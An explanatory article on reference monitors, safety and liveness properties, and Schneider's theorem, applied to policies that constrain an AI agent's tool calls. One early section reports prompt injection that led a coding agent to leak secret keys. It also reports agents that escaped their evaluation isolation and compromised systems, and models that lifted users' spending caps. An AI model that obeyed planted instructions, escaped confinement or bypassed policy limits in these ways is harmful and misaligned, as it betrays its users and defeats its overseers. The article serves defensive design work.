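# Reference monitors and enforceable policies for AI agent tool calls

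## Tool-using agents, execution traces and policies

A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every security-relevant action of an untrusted program before the action takes effect. The term comes from 1972 work on operating systems. Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by requesting actions in a loop and reading the results. An agent may send email, move money or delete files, and some of those actions are irreversible. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule on an agent depends partly on how the monitor is built and partly on the rule itself, since there are rules that no monitor can enforce. Identifying those rules requires an exact account of what an agent does and what a rule is.

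### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model can then output a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools, and surrounding software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The cycle begins when the application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments. The application runs the matching code, adds the results to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which requests more calls or gives its final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and advises developers to assume that any reply may contain several calls. Its sample code matches the name `send_email` to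 a function that takes a recipient and a body, and raises an error for unrecognised names.

So ordinary code holds each proposed action before it is carried out. A monitor belongs at this point, where it inspects each action and decides how to handle it. For some tools, the developer has no access to this point. Anthropic runs web searches and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually receives information about these calls only after they have finished, which is too late for a monitor inside the application to stop them.

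### The model as an untrusted program

A model can propose a harmful call by mistake, for instance by reading $100 as $1,000. An attacker can also cause one through prompt injection, which means planting text in content the agent reads so that the agent departs from its user's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes how instructions hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through `ping`, a network command it could run without human approval. A model may also try to break out of its confinement. The same paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

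The paper makes no assumptions about the model. An operating system's kernel has to handle any request safely, even from a hostile process, and the software around an agent should meet the same standard, whatever the cause of a bad request. Designers of agent monitors now include this requirement in their threat models. *L3M* (2026), which presents an agent runtime with machine-checked proofs, assumes that the injection succeeds and that the model follows the planted instructions. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising tool calls, aims to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

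According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), untrusted data can override a rule in the model's prompt that is supposed to govern it, because both reach the model in the same input. This seems to happen with spending limits in practice. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), a trade-press report, describes tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps.

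*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares the two approaches. It tested two small open-weights models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in 156 attack episodes for each defence. With a monitor that tied permissions to the user's task, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65%, and the larger model from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text as such and adding a detector lowered these rates to 12% and 0%, so this combination beat the monitor on the larger model.

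That last result is serious evidence, but it is not conclusive, because nobody adapted the attacks to the defence. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which Nasr and others did adapt their attacks and bypassed twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A low rate of obedience describes only one model under one set of attacks. The argument for a monitor is that its guarantee does not depend on what the model proposes.

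However, the guarantee covers only written rules. *Agenra* acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement the application's developer forgets. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model, their strongest monitor allowed at least one unauthorised action in 23.1% of episodes. These were mostly permitted calls with bad content, such as a false report or an email with a phishing link.

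### An assistant and seven rules

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of agent monitors, describes an assistant that handles email and payments through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Suppose a company gives such an assistant three more tools, `read_inbox()`, `read_file(name)` and `freeze_card(number)`, and wants it to follow seven rules.

- Read-then-send rule: once the assistant has read a customer file, no email leaves the company.
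- Daily cap: transfers to any one recipient total at most $1,000 a day.
- Pay-then-confirm rule: a confirmation eventually follows every payment.
- Eventual-stop rule: every run of the assistant ends.
- 60-second freeze: when someone reports a card lost, the assistant freezes it within 60 seconds.
- Salary-secrecy rule: outgoing emails reveal nothing about the salary file.
- Personal-data rule: no email containing personal data goes to a recipient whom the company has not approved.

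The cap, the pay-then-confirm rule and the personal-data rule follow Ray's examples closely. The read-then-send rule adapts an example from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), in which an ordinary program may not send messages after it reads a file.

Now a user asks the assistant to refund a customer, Ms Ortega, and to let her know. It makes four calls:

1. `read_inbox()`
2. `read_file("customers/ortega.pdf")`
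3. `transfer("Ortega", 400)`
4. `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "Your refund of $400 is on its way.")`

This sequence is a trace, which is the finite or infinite sequence of actions in one execution. A prefix of a trace is any initial part of it, such as the first two calls above. The definition includes infinite traces because an agent may run without end, and some rules concern such runs. Whoever models the system decides what counts as an action. The daily cap requires a date for each transfer, which Ray's model takes from a trusted clock. The freeze requires the trace to include the arrival of a lost-card report as well as the calls.

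The trace respects the daily cap if this was the day's only business with Ms Ortega, and call 4 provides the confirmation that call 3 made necessary. But the trace breaks the read-then-send rule, because the assistant sent an email outside the company after reading a customer file. The rule forbids this email even though nobody at the company would object to it, and a monitor can judge the email only by the rule.

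### Policies and properties

Schneider defines a security policy broadly, as a predicate on sets of traces. A system is acceptable under a policy if the predicate is true of the set of all traces the system can produce.

Many policies have a simpler form. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, following Schneider, call a policy a property if one can check it on each trace separately. In symbols, a policy Q is a property if there is a predicate P on single traces such that, for every set of traces Σ,

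Q(Σ) ⇔ for every σ in Σ, P(σ).

The daily cap is a property because the company can check each trace separately, and the system passes if every trace does. Ligatti and colleagues give an example of a policy that is not a property: a requirement that the cryptographic keys used across all executions be uniformly distributed. No single execution can satisfy or violate that, because one key has no distribution. Schneider's example is the flow of information from one variable to another, which depends partly on the values the second variable takes in executions that did not happen. The distinction matters because a monitor watches one trace at a time.

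### Safety and liveness

Properties come in two basic kinds. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second notion exact and set it beside a formal definition of the first. They worked with infinite sequences of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its final state forever. Ligatti and colleagues restate the definitions for finite and infinite sequences of actions, which suits tool calls better. Write σ′ ≼ σ when σ′ is a prefix of σ. A property P is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

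¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite σ′ ≼ σ such that, for every τ with σ′ ≼ τ, ¬P(τ).

Whenever a trace violates P, some finite prefix of it already contains the violation, and no continuation can repair it. For example, the refund trace violates the read-then-send rule at call 4, when the email goes out after the file read, and nothing the assistant does afterwards can change that. Security automata, which are state machines that read a trace action by action, can express rules of this kind. The definition requires only that there be an identifiable point at which the "bad thing" has happened. As Alpern and Schneider remark, this means a safety property can never require that something eventually happen.

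A property P is a liveness property if

for every finite σ there is a τ such that σ ≼ τ and P(τ).

Some rules can still be satisfied no matter what has happened so far, and the pay-then-confirm rule is an example. After call 3 the trace does not satisfy it because the confirmation is missing, but call 4 supplies the confirmation. The rule sets no deadline, so the assistant could have read a thousand more files before confirming and still satisfied it. An observer who sees only what has happened so far can therefore never identify a moment when the assistant broke the rule.

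Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is the rule that the assistant must eventually send an email and do nothing but read before then. A transfer before the first email violates the rule no matter what follows, so the rule is not a liveness property. An endless trace of file reads also violates it, but every finite prefix of that trace could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule, so it is not a safety property either. The rule combines a safety property, that no action other than a read comes before the first email, with a liveness property, that the assistant eventually sends an email.

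Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Their proof uses topology, but the two sets can be defined without it. S contains every trace whose finite prefixes can all be extended to traces that satisfy P. L contains the traces that satisfy P and all traces outside S.

S is a safety property because every trace outside S has a finite prefix with no extension that satisfies P, so every other trace with that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite trace is in L or has an extension in L. If some extension satisfies P, that extension is in L. If none does, the trace itself is outside S and therefore in L. Every trace that satisfies P is in both S and L. Conversely, a trace in both must satisfy P, because L contains only traces that satisfy P or are outside S.

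A combination of safety properties is also a safety property, so a company can add prohibitions one at a time and the result will still be one. Combining liveness properties doesn't always produce a liveness property. For example, "every run ends" and "no run ever ends" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.

### Soundness and transparency

A monitor receives the agent's proposed trace σ and outputs a trace τ, which is the only trace observable from outside. For Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor enforces a property P if it is sound and transparent. It is sound if τ satisfies P for every σ. It is transparent if τ is equivalent to σ whenever σ already satisfies P, and the strictest version requires the two traces to be identical.

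Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. If a monitor blocks every call, τ is always the empty trace, which contains no emails after file reads and no transfers above $1,000. The monitor is therefore sound for the read-then-send rule and the daily cap, as it is for every safety property that permits inaction, but it is useless because the assistant can never use a tool. It is not transparent, because it blocks even a lone transfer of $400, which satisfies the daily cap. A monitor that allows every call is transparent, because it never changes a compliant trace, but it also lets violations through.

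Some real systems do end up blocking every action. Ray tested 23 judges, fallible classifiers that estimate whether an action breaks a rule, and set each one's threshold to hold the risk of missing a violation to 5%. At those thresholds, all 23 judges blocked everything.

Definitions of transparency also differ on whether a monitor may delay a compliant call. Ligatti and colleagues compare whole traces, so a monitor may hold a compliant email for two minutes and then release it, provided that the complete output matches what the agent proposed. Ray's definition compares the proposed and output traces after every step, so the same delay violates transparency. This definition is meant for a gate, a monitor that must allow, block or replace each call when the agent proposes it.

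## The reference monitor and its three requirements (1972–2007)

Soundness and transparency describe how a monitor handles the actions it receives. They guarantee nothing about actions that bypass it, or about a monitor whose rules the untrusted program can rewrite. Designers of military computers faced both problems around 1970, and their requirements still define a reference monitor.

### The Air Force's problem

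The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer that held both classified and unclassified data. It had mostly avoided the problem by running separate computers or by clearing every user for the most secret data on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on the problem. The panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40%.

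The main threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote a hostile program. The hardware of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system usually ran with this check switched off because it had to reach all of memory. Anderson explains in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that all of an operating system's 100,000 or more instructions therefore had to be correct, since an attacker could use a flaw in any privileged part to seize control.

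Testing could not show that a system was secure. Every known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a team's failure would have proved little, because the team might have missed the flaws.

The panel proposed to control every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs. A table, the access matrix, lists which kinds of access each user or program has to each of these. The reference monitor was the abstract idea that every reference must be checked against such a table. Anderson called the hardware and software that carry out the check the "reference validation mechanism". The distinction let designers argue that a system was secure by first proving that an abstract model was secure and then demonstrating that the mechanism matched it. Later writers often drop the distinction. For example, *A Decade of OS Access-Control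 Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) uses "reference monitor" for the component that centralises access control.

### Three requirements

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Complete mediation: no relevant action can take effect without passing the monitor.
- Tamper-proofness: the untrusted program cannot alter the monitor, its rules or its records.
- Verifiability: the monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Anderson equated this with being able to prove it correct.

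Without complete mediation, a program can bypass the policy by taking an unguarded path. Some early tools for screening system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, had this flaw. A Unix program normally makes these requests through functions in a shared library, so developers put their checks there. But a program can skip the library and call the kernel directly, as *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) points out. The read-then-send rule would fail in the same way if the monitor checked `send_email` but the assistant could also send mail by running a script.

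If the monitor is not tamper-proof, the program it checks can change the rules. To enforce the daily cap, a monitor has to keep a record of how much each recipient has received today. An assistant that could edit this record could reset it to zero before each transfer, and the monitor would approve every transfer while working as designed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe how hardware can prevent such tampering in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A register holds the limits of the memory that a program may use, and only code in a privileged state can change the register. A user program can switch the processor into that state only by handing control to the supervisor, a trusted program, at a planned entry point.

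Verifiability is the basis for believing that a monitor has the other two properties. A very large monitor may guard every path and protect all its rules from modification, but nobody can establish this by inspecting it.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware checked every memory reference by a user's program, but most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended, even when it was acting for a user, so the check failed complete mediation. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since attackers had defeated it in several penetration exercises. Anderson said that a similar criticism applied to all other commercial systems, and he doubted that anyone could make an existing system secure by adding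 protection to it.

A mechanism that meets all three requirements still depends on conditions outside it. Anderson's design assumes that the system correctly identifies its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody can tamper with communications, and that the hardware works.

### Principles for building the monitor

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles, four of which apply directly to monitors. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable.

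Under complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about the common shortcut of reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose the company approves a recipient for personal data in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon. A monitor that reuses the morning's result will still let the assistant send that recipient personal data in the afternoon. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore required systems to update stored results whenever authority changes.

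Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Normal use does not reveal flaws in protection, because ordinary users do not try improper ways to gain access. Finding these flaws requires inspecting the software line by line, which is practical only if there is little of it.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The panel's chairman, E. L. Glaser, had suggested this in 1965. If a designer forgets to permit a legitimate action, enforcement is no longer transparent, but a user soon complains. If the designer instead lists prohibitions and forgets one, enforcement is no longer sound, because the system allows a harmful action, perhaps without anyone noticing.

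Least privilege means giving each program only the authority it needs for its job. This limits the damage from an error or an attack, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. For example, an assistant that only answers billing questions should not have the `transfer` tool. Removing it protects the company even if the rule for transfers contains a mistake.

### The trusted computing base

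A monitor can be correct and still fail because of something it relies on. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the guarantee. It includes the monitor, the processor and the programs that administrators use to change permissions. It can also include the tools used to build the monitor. Anderson wanted designers to certify that the compiler contained no hidden "trap-doors", or to check its output independently.

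A component is "trusted" here if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, adds that a system must be trusted for something, so the boundary of the trusted computing base depends on the policy. The clock that dates transfers is in the trusted computing base for the daily cap, because jumping ahead by a day would reset the total, but not for the read-then-send rule, which doesn't depend on the clock.

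The US Department of Defense included this idea in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of December 1985, commonly called the Orange Book. Evaluators graded systems from class D, the lowest, to A1. From class B3 upwards, the trusted computing base had to meet Anderson's three requirements. Class A1 added no protective features but required the developer to specify the design formally and verify it.

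Commercial customers wanted much less. Lampson observed in 1990 that they did not even ask for a way to check that their software had not changed since the day before, probably because vendors did not offer one.

### The confused deputy

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still permit an action that nobody with the right to authorise it has authorised. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

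The check worked correctly, but it tested only which program made the request. Tymshare had authorised the compiler to write statistics, and the user had authorised it to write output. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for each request. A program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

The obvious repairs did not work well. A rule against writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and a rule against writing anywhere in the directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

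Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and grant access to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't pass one. The compiler still has to use the right capability for each task, since it also holds one for the statistics file and could write debugging output there by mistake. Researchers disputed for years whether capabilities differ in substance from ordinary access lists. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that the two are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks.

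Prompt injection can make an assistant a confused deputy. The company authorises it to make transfers, and an attacker sends an email instructing it to transfer $400 to them. A monitor that checks only whether this assistant may call `transfer` will allow the payment, which is also within the daily cap.

### What operating systems taught about mediation

During the 1990s and 2000s, many developers tried to add monitors to existing operating systems by intercepting programs' system calls on their way to the kernel, a technique called interposition. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel describes the problems he and his colleagues had while building one such tool, Janus. In Janus, a small kernel module paused each sensitive call while a separate program outside the kernel decided whether to allow it.

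Some of the trouble came from indirect paths. A program that cannot open any file can still create one by crashing, if the system saves the contents of its memory to disk. Two programs can also leak secret data that neither could leak alone, if one can read the data and the other has network access. A monitor has to account for these paths as well as the obvious calls.

Janus also kept its own record of some facts the kernel already tracked, such as the type of each network connection. The developers overlooked a system call that changed these facts, so the record could become wrong and Janus could approve a forbidden connection. They were experienced Unix programmers, and several other people had looked over the code, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The developers fixed it by having Janus query the kernel directly.

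A monitor could do harm even by correctly refusing a call. Some programs start with high privileges and then make a system call to give them up. If the monitor blocks that call and the program ignores the error, the program keeps running with its high privileges. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common programs. He recommended allowing calls that reduce privilege, or stopping the whole program if the policy forbids them.

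The most persistent difficulty was the check-then-use race, in which a monitor approves an action based on information that can change before the action takes effect. The table shows the general pattern beside an example in which an application handles two $600 transfers to Ms Ortega at the same time.

| Time | In general | Under the daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor checks an action against shared information and approves it. | The monitor approves transfer A because today's total is $0. |
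| 2 | The information changes, and the approval is no longer valid. | Transfer B, which the monitor approved on the same basis, takes effect. The total is now $600. |
| 3 | The system carries out the action anyway. | Transfer A takes effect. The total is now $1,200. |

Each approval was correct when the monitor gave it, but together the transfers exceed the $1,000 cap. This can happen without an attacker, because a model can request both transfers in one reply. In an operating system, a hostile program can cause the race deliberately by changing a request's arguments after the monitor reads them but before the kernel does.

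Robert Watson showed in 2007 that a system call does not happen all at once, as designers of interposition tools had assumed, and so leaves time for such a change. He demonstrated working attacks on policies built on two interposition frameworks. In a blog post about the work, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007), he calls such races trivial to construct, even on a single-processor machine. He concluded that developers should put the checks inside the kernel. Researchers have continued to study interposition, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) addresses its pitfalls with a new system called K23.

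There are two main ways to prevent the race. The monitor can copy the arguments to memory that the program cannot change, and the system then uses only that copy. Janus did this, and it took about a quarter of the code in its kernel module. Copying the arguments does not protect other shared information, such as the total in the table. The system can protect that information by locking it before the check and releasing it only after the action. With a lock on the total, transfer B would wait until transfer A had taken effect, and the monitor would then refuse B.

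Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding access rules to Linux, runs its checks inside the kernel, where they can use the kernel's own locks. Just before the kernel uses an internal object such as an open file, a call known as a hook passes the decision to a policy module, which allows or refuses the access. Developers have to place these hooks throughout the kernel's code, and if they miss one, some accesses go unchecked.

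Watson describes the resulting trade-off in a similar framework, with about 250 kinds of check, for the FreeBSD operating system. More detailed checks allow more precise policies but make those policies more complex. Calling the checks from fewer places makes the system easier to verify, but too few calls leave gaps, so complete mediation makes verification harder.

Watson's framework also does not pass a policy the data that a program is writing to a file. The kernel locks the file during both the check and the write, but the data is still in the program's own memory, where the program could change it after the check. A policy module can therefore decide at this hook who may write to which file, but it cannot reliably decide what they may write. To enforce a rule about content, such as the personal-data rule, a monitor needs its own copy of the message and must ensure that only this copy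 is sent.

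## Safety properties and Schneider's theorem (1977–2000)

A monitor can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. Schneider proved in 2000 that a large class of monitors can enforce only safety properties. The idea of a safety property came from a different field, research on proving programs correct.

### From proofs to monitors

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) studied programs that run several processes at the same time and have far too many possible executions to test. He divided the properties that a proof must establish into safety properties and liveness properties. He later explained that he was generalising two notions from Robert Floyd's work, partial correctness (a program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (it does stop). He needed broader terms because few multiprocess programs were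 supposed to stop.

Safety and liveness required different proofs. In one of Lamport's examples, a process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b, and another takes them out. The number of messages must never fall below 0 or rise above b. For each point in the program, Lamport wrote a condition strong enough to guarantee this. He then showed that the conditions hold at the start and that no step by either process can make them false.

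A monitor can enforce a safety property in a similar way. It checks each step and refuses any that would violate the property, so nobody has to prove that every step the program might take is harmless. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that an agent monitor is sound in this sense: if the trace so far complies and the monitor approves a call, the trace with that call added also complies. If the empty trace complies, so does every finite trace the monitor allows.

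Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a security kernel, the small trusted core of a secure system, could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that it could rule out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. According to Schneider, Rushby also concluded that kernels cannot enforce liveness properties, but his argument was informal and depended on the operations a kernel provides. Schneider wanted to identify what makes a policy enforceable by any mechanism that monitors a program as it runs.

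### What an execution monitor knows

Schneider defines a class of mechanisms, EM (for "execution monitoring"), that watch the steps of a program, called the target, and terminate it when it is about to violate the policy. The class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms. A step can be as small as a memory access or as large as a method call, so a tool call can also be a step.

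An execution monitor observes only the steps the target has taken and the one it is about to take, not what the target will do later or might have done instead. The class of execution monitors therefore excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse the program's text. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper point out in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that the text describes all the program's possible behaviours. An analysis of the text might therefore establish that a program terminates, a property no execution monitor can enforce.

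### Deriving the theorem

From this definition Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet before an execution monitor can enforce it.

The monitor evaluates each trace on its own, so the policy must be a property, which means it is defined by a predicate P on single traces. The salary-secrecy rule is not a property, because whether an email reveals something about the salary file depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the file had been different.

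**A rejected prefix stays rejected.** For every finite trace σ′,

¬P(σ′) ⇒ for every τ with σ′ ≼ τ, ¬P(τ).

Suppose the trace so far violates P but some continuation would satisfy it. The monitor cannot predict whether that continuation will happen. If the target stopped immediately, the trace so far would be the complete trace, so the monitor has to prohibit it, which also prohibits the continuation that satisfies P. A monitor therefore cannot enforce the pay-then-confirm rule. The trace violates the rule just after `transfer("Ortega", 400)`, and a confirmation would repair it, but a monitor that prohibits the unconfirmed transfer also prevents the confirmed one.

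**Every rejection comes after finitely many steps.** For every trace σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite σ′ ≼ σ such that ¬P(σ′).

A monitor must be able to reject a violating trace after finitely many steps, because it cannot watch an infinite trace to its end. This is impossible for the eventual-stop rule. An endless run violates the rule, but the assistant could still comply by stopping at any step, so there is no step at which the monitor should intervene.

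If a trace σ violates a property P that meets these conditions, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ that violates P, because every rejection comes after finitely many steps. Every trace that begins with σ′ also violates P, because a rejected prefix stays rejected. P is therefore a safety property. This proves Schneider's theorem that no execution monitor can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

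The theorem is about enforcing a policy exactly. A monitor that blocks all payments makes every trace satisfy the pay-then-confirm rule, which is not a safety property. But the policy it enforces exactly is a ban on payments, which is much stricter and is a safety property.

### Why some safety properties remain unenforceable

In the body of his paper, Schneider proves only that enforceable policies are safety properties, and he says explicitly that the converse does not hold. *Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, also says that the converse fails and attributes this to the monitor's limited memory. People still often summarise the theorem as saying that monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties. The abstract of Schneider's paper probably encourages this, since it offers a precise characterisation of the enforceable policies and automata that specify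 "exactly that class". Ray's short summary, that execution monitors enforce safety properties, is also easy to read as a claim about all of them.

Every safety property meets the three conditions, so they do not explain the gap. A trace that violates a safety property has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. That prefix already violates the property, so the rejection comes after finitely many steps. Extending a finite violating trace cannot help, because the extension begins with the same prefix. The conditions are necessary for a monitor to enforce a policy, but they do not ensure that anyone can build the monitor. For that, Schneider names three further assumptions.

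- Bounded memory: a real monitor has finite memory, but some safety properties require it to store more and more. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, since that sum can grow without limit. He expected little trouble from this in practice because real policies seem to need only modest storage. The daily cap, for instance, needs one total for each recipient paid that day.
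- Control over the target: the monitor must be able to prevent the next step. It can stop an assistant but not the passage of time, so a rule with a deadline in seconds, such as the 60-second freeze, can be a safety property and still be unenforceable.
- Integrity of the mechanism: the target must not be able to bypass or corrupt the monitor, which Anderson's requirements of complete mediation and tamper-proofness already cover.

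### Security automata

Schneider specifies enforceable policies with security automata. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) had already characterised safety properties by the structure of Büchi automata, state machines that accept or reject infinite sequences. A security automaton belongs to this family and also handles finite sequences. It has a countable set of states, some of them initial, and a transition function δ, where δ(q, a) is the set of states the automaton may enter from state q on action a.

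The automaton keeps a set X of current states, which at first contains all the initial states. When it reads an action a, it replaces X with

the union of δ(q, a) over all q in X.

If X becomes empty, the automaton has no permitted transition and rejects the trace. Many automata allow at most one next state, so X contains one state until the automaton rejects the trace. Schneider also requires that a program always be able to compute whether an action permits a given transition.

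To enforce the policy, a monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. Before each step, it checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step. If so, the monitor allows the step and updates the automaton's state. If not, it terminates the target.

The automaton for the read-then-send rule needs only two states, "not read" and "read", and starts in "not read". Reading a customer file moves it to "read", and every other call leaves it in "not read". Once in "read", it stays there for every call except an email to someone outside the company, for which it has no transition. Schneider's original version has the same two states.

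Suppose that the assistant acknowledges Ms Ortega's request before it looks up her file. Its five calls have these results:

| Call | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_inbox()` | not read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| 2. `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "We are checking your refund.")` | not read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| 3. `read_file("customers/ortega.pdf")` | not read | Allowed, state becomes "read" |
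| 4. `transfer("Ortega", 400)` | read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| 5. `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "Your refund of $400 is on its way.")` | read | No transition, so the monitor ends the run |

Calls 2 and 5 use the same tool and recipient and differ only in their history, so a monitor that judged each call alone would have to allow both or block both. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents and cites Schneider's theorem as its theoretical limit. To distinguish such calls, it adds conditions on order and history to ordinary access-control rules.

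The output is the trace of calls 1 to 4, which satisfies the rule. Terminating the target always complies with a safety property, because every prefix of a compliant trace also complies. But termination can break other rules. Here the shortened trace violates the pay-then-confirm rule, because Ms Ortega has received her refund without a confirmation.

The monitor is sound for the read-then-send rule because it enters the "read" state when the agent first reads a customer file, never leaves that state, and blocks all email outside the company while in it. It is also transparent, because it refuses only calls that would violate the rule. An execution monitor can therefore enforce the rule exactly, with a single bit of memory, as long as it intercepts every call and correctly identifies which ones read customer files or send email outside the company.

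For rules with more states, Schneider writes the automaton as a list of guarded commands, each with a condition and an update to the stored state. In this notation, the main line of the daily cap would be

transfer(r, x) and total[r] + x ≤ 1000 → total[r] := total[r] + x,

where total[r] is the amount recipient r has received today. Another command would reset the totals at midnight. Schneider also shows that an automaton can store a whole access matrix and update it as users gain and lose rights, so the table lookup in Anderson's reference monitor is a special case.

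### Combining and tightening rules

A company can enforce several safety properties at once with a single automaton that rejects a trace if and only if at least one of the separate automata would reject it. For the read-then-send rule and the daily cap, the combined automaton stores both the read state and the payment totals, and allows a call only when both separate automata would allow it. Running the two monitors one after the other has the same effect.

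Schneider recommends writing a policy as a collection of simple automata, which are easier to understand than one large automaton. Different components can then enforce different rules. A payment service could enforce the daily cap by itself, because all the relevant transfers pass through it. The company would then need to trust only that service to enforce the cap. The read-then-send rule is harder to assign to a single component, because the component that blocks the email must also know about file reads.

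A monitor can also enforce a policy P′ that is stricter than the policy P the company wants. If every trace that satisfies P′ also satisfies P, a monitor that is sound for P′ is sound for P. For example, a ban on outside email after the assistant reads any file guarantees the read-then-send rule, and the monitor no longer has to recognise customer files. However, the ban also prevents the assistant from reading a price list and then sending it to a customer.

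Stricter policies can also approximate rules that no execution monitor can enforce exactly. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. For the salary-secrecy rule, a company might block all outgoing email once the assistant has read the salary file, even email unrelated to salaries.

### Refusing a step instead of ending the run

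Schneider considers a less drastic alternative to terminating a program over one forbidden step. The monitor notifies the program that the step is not allowed, and the program can then try another.

Some recent agent monitors work this way. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor pauses each call and calculates the state it would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards it, blocks the call and returns structured feedback so that the agent can recover. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* prompts the model again for a compliant call and returns an error after a fixed number of failed attempts. In the refund example, the assistant could respond to the refusal of call 5 by emailing a colleague inside the company, who could then write to Ms Ortega.

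Notification makes a monitor more useful, but Schneider argues that it does not let the monitor enforce more policies. A monitor that may either notify or terminate can enforce the same policies as one that only terminates. A monitor that must always notify can enforce fewer, because sometimes no compliant next step exists. Suppose a rule requires the first call after a lost-card report to freeze the card, and a customer reports two lost cards in one message. The assistant can freeze only one card per call, so any next call violates the rule. The monitor can keep the trace compliant only by terminating the assistant, which leaves both cards active.

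Schneider also thought that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one was not materially different from terminating the program. Later work showed that monitors can enforce more policies when they can suppress actions and insert them later.

### Monitors inside the program

Operating systems usually keep the monitor separate from the program it checks. Erlingsson and Schneider's *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (1999) describes two disadvantages of this separation. Switching between the program and the monitor takes time, and the monitor can only apply rules about events that reach it, such as system calls. Many policies concern events inside an application that never involve the operating system.

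Their system, SASI, rewrites a program before it runs and inserts the monitor into its code, making it an inlined reference monitor. SASI first places a copy of the security automaton before every instruction. For each instruction, it then deletes the transitions that cannot occur there and translates the rest into machine code. An instruction that is irrelevant to the policy ends up with no check.

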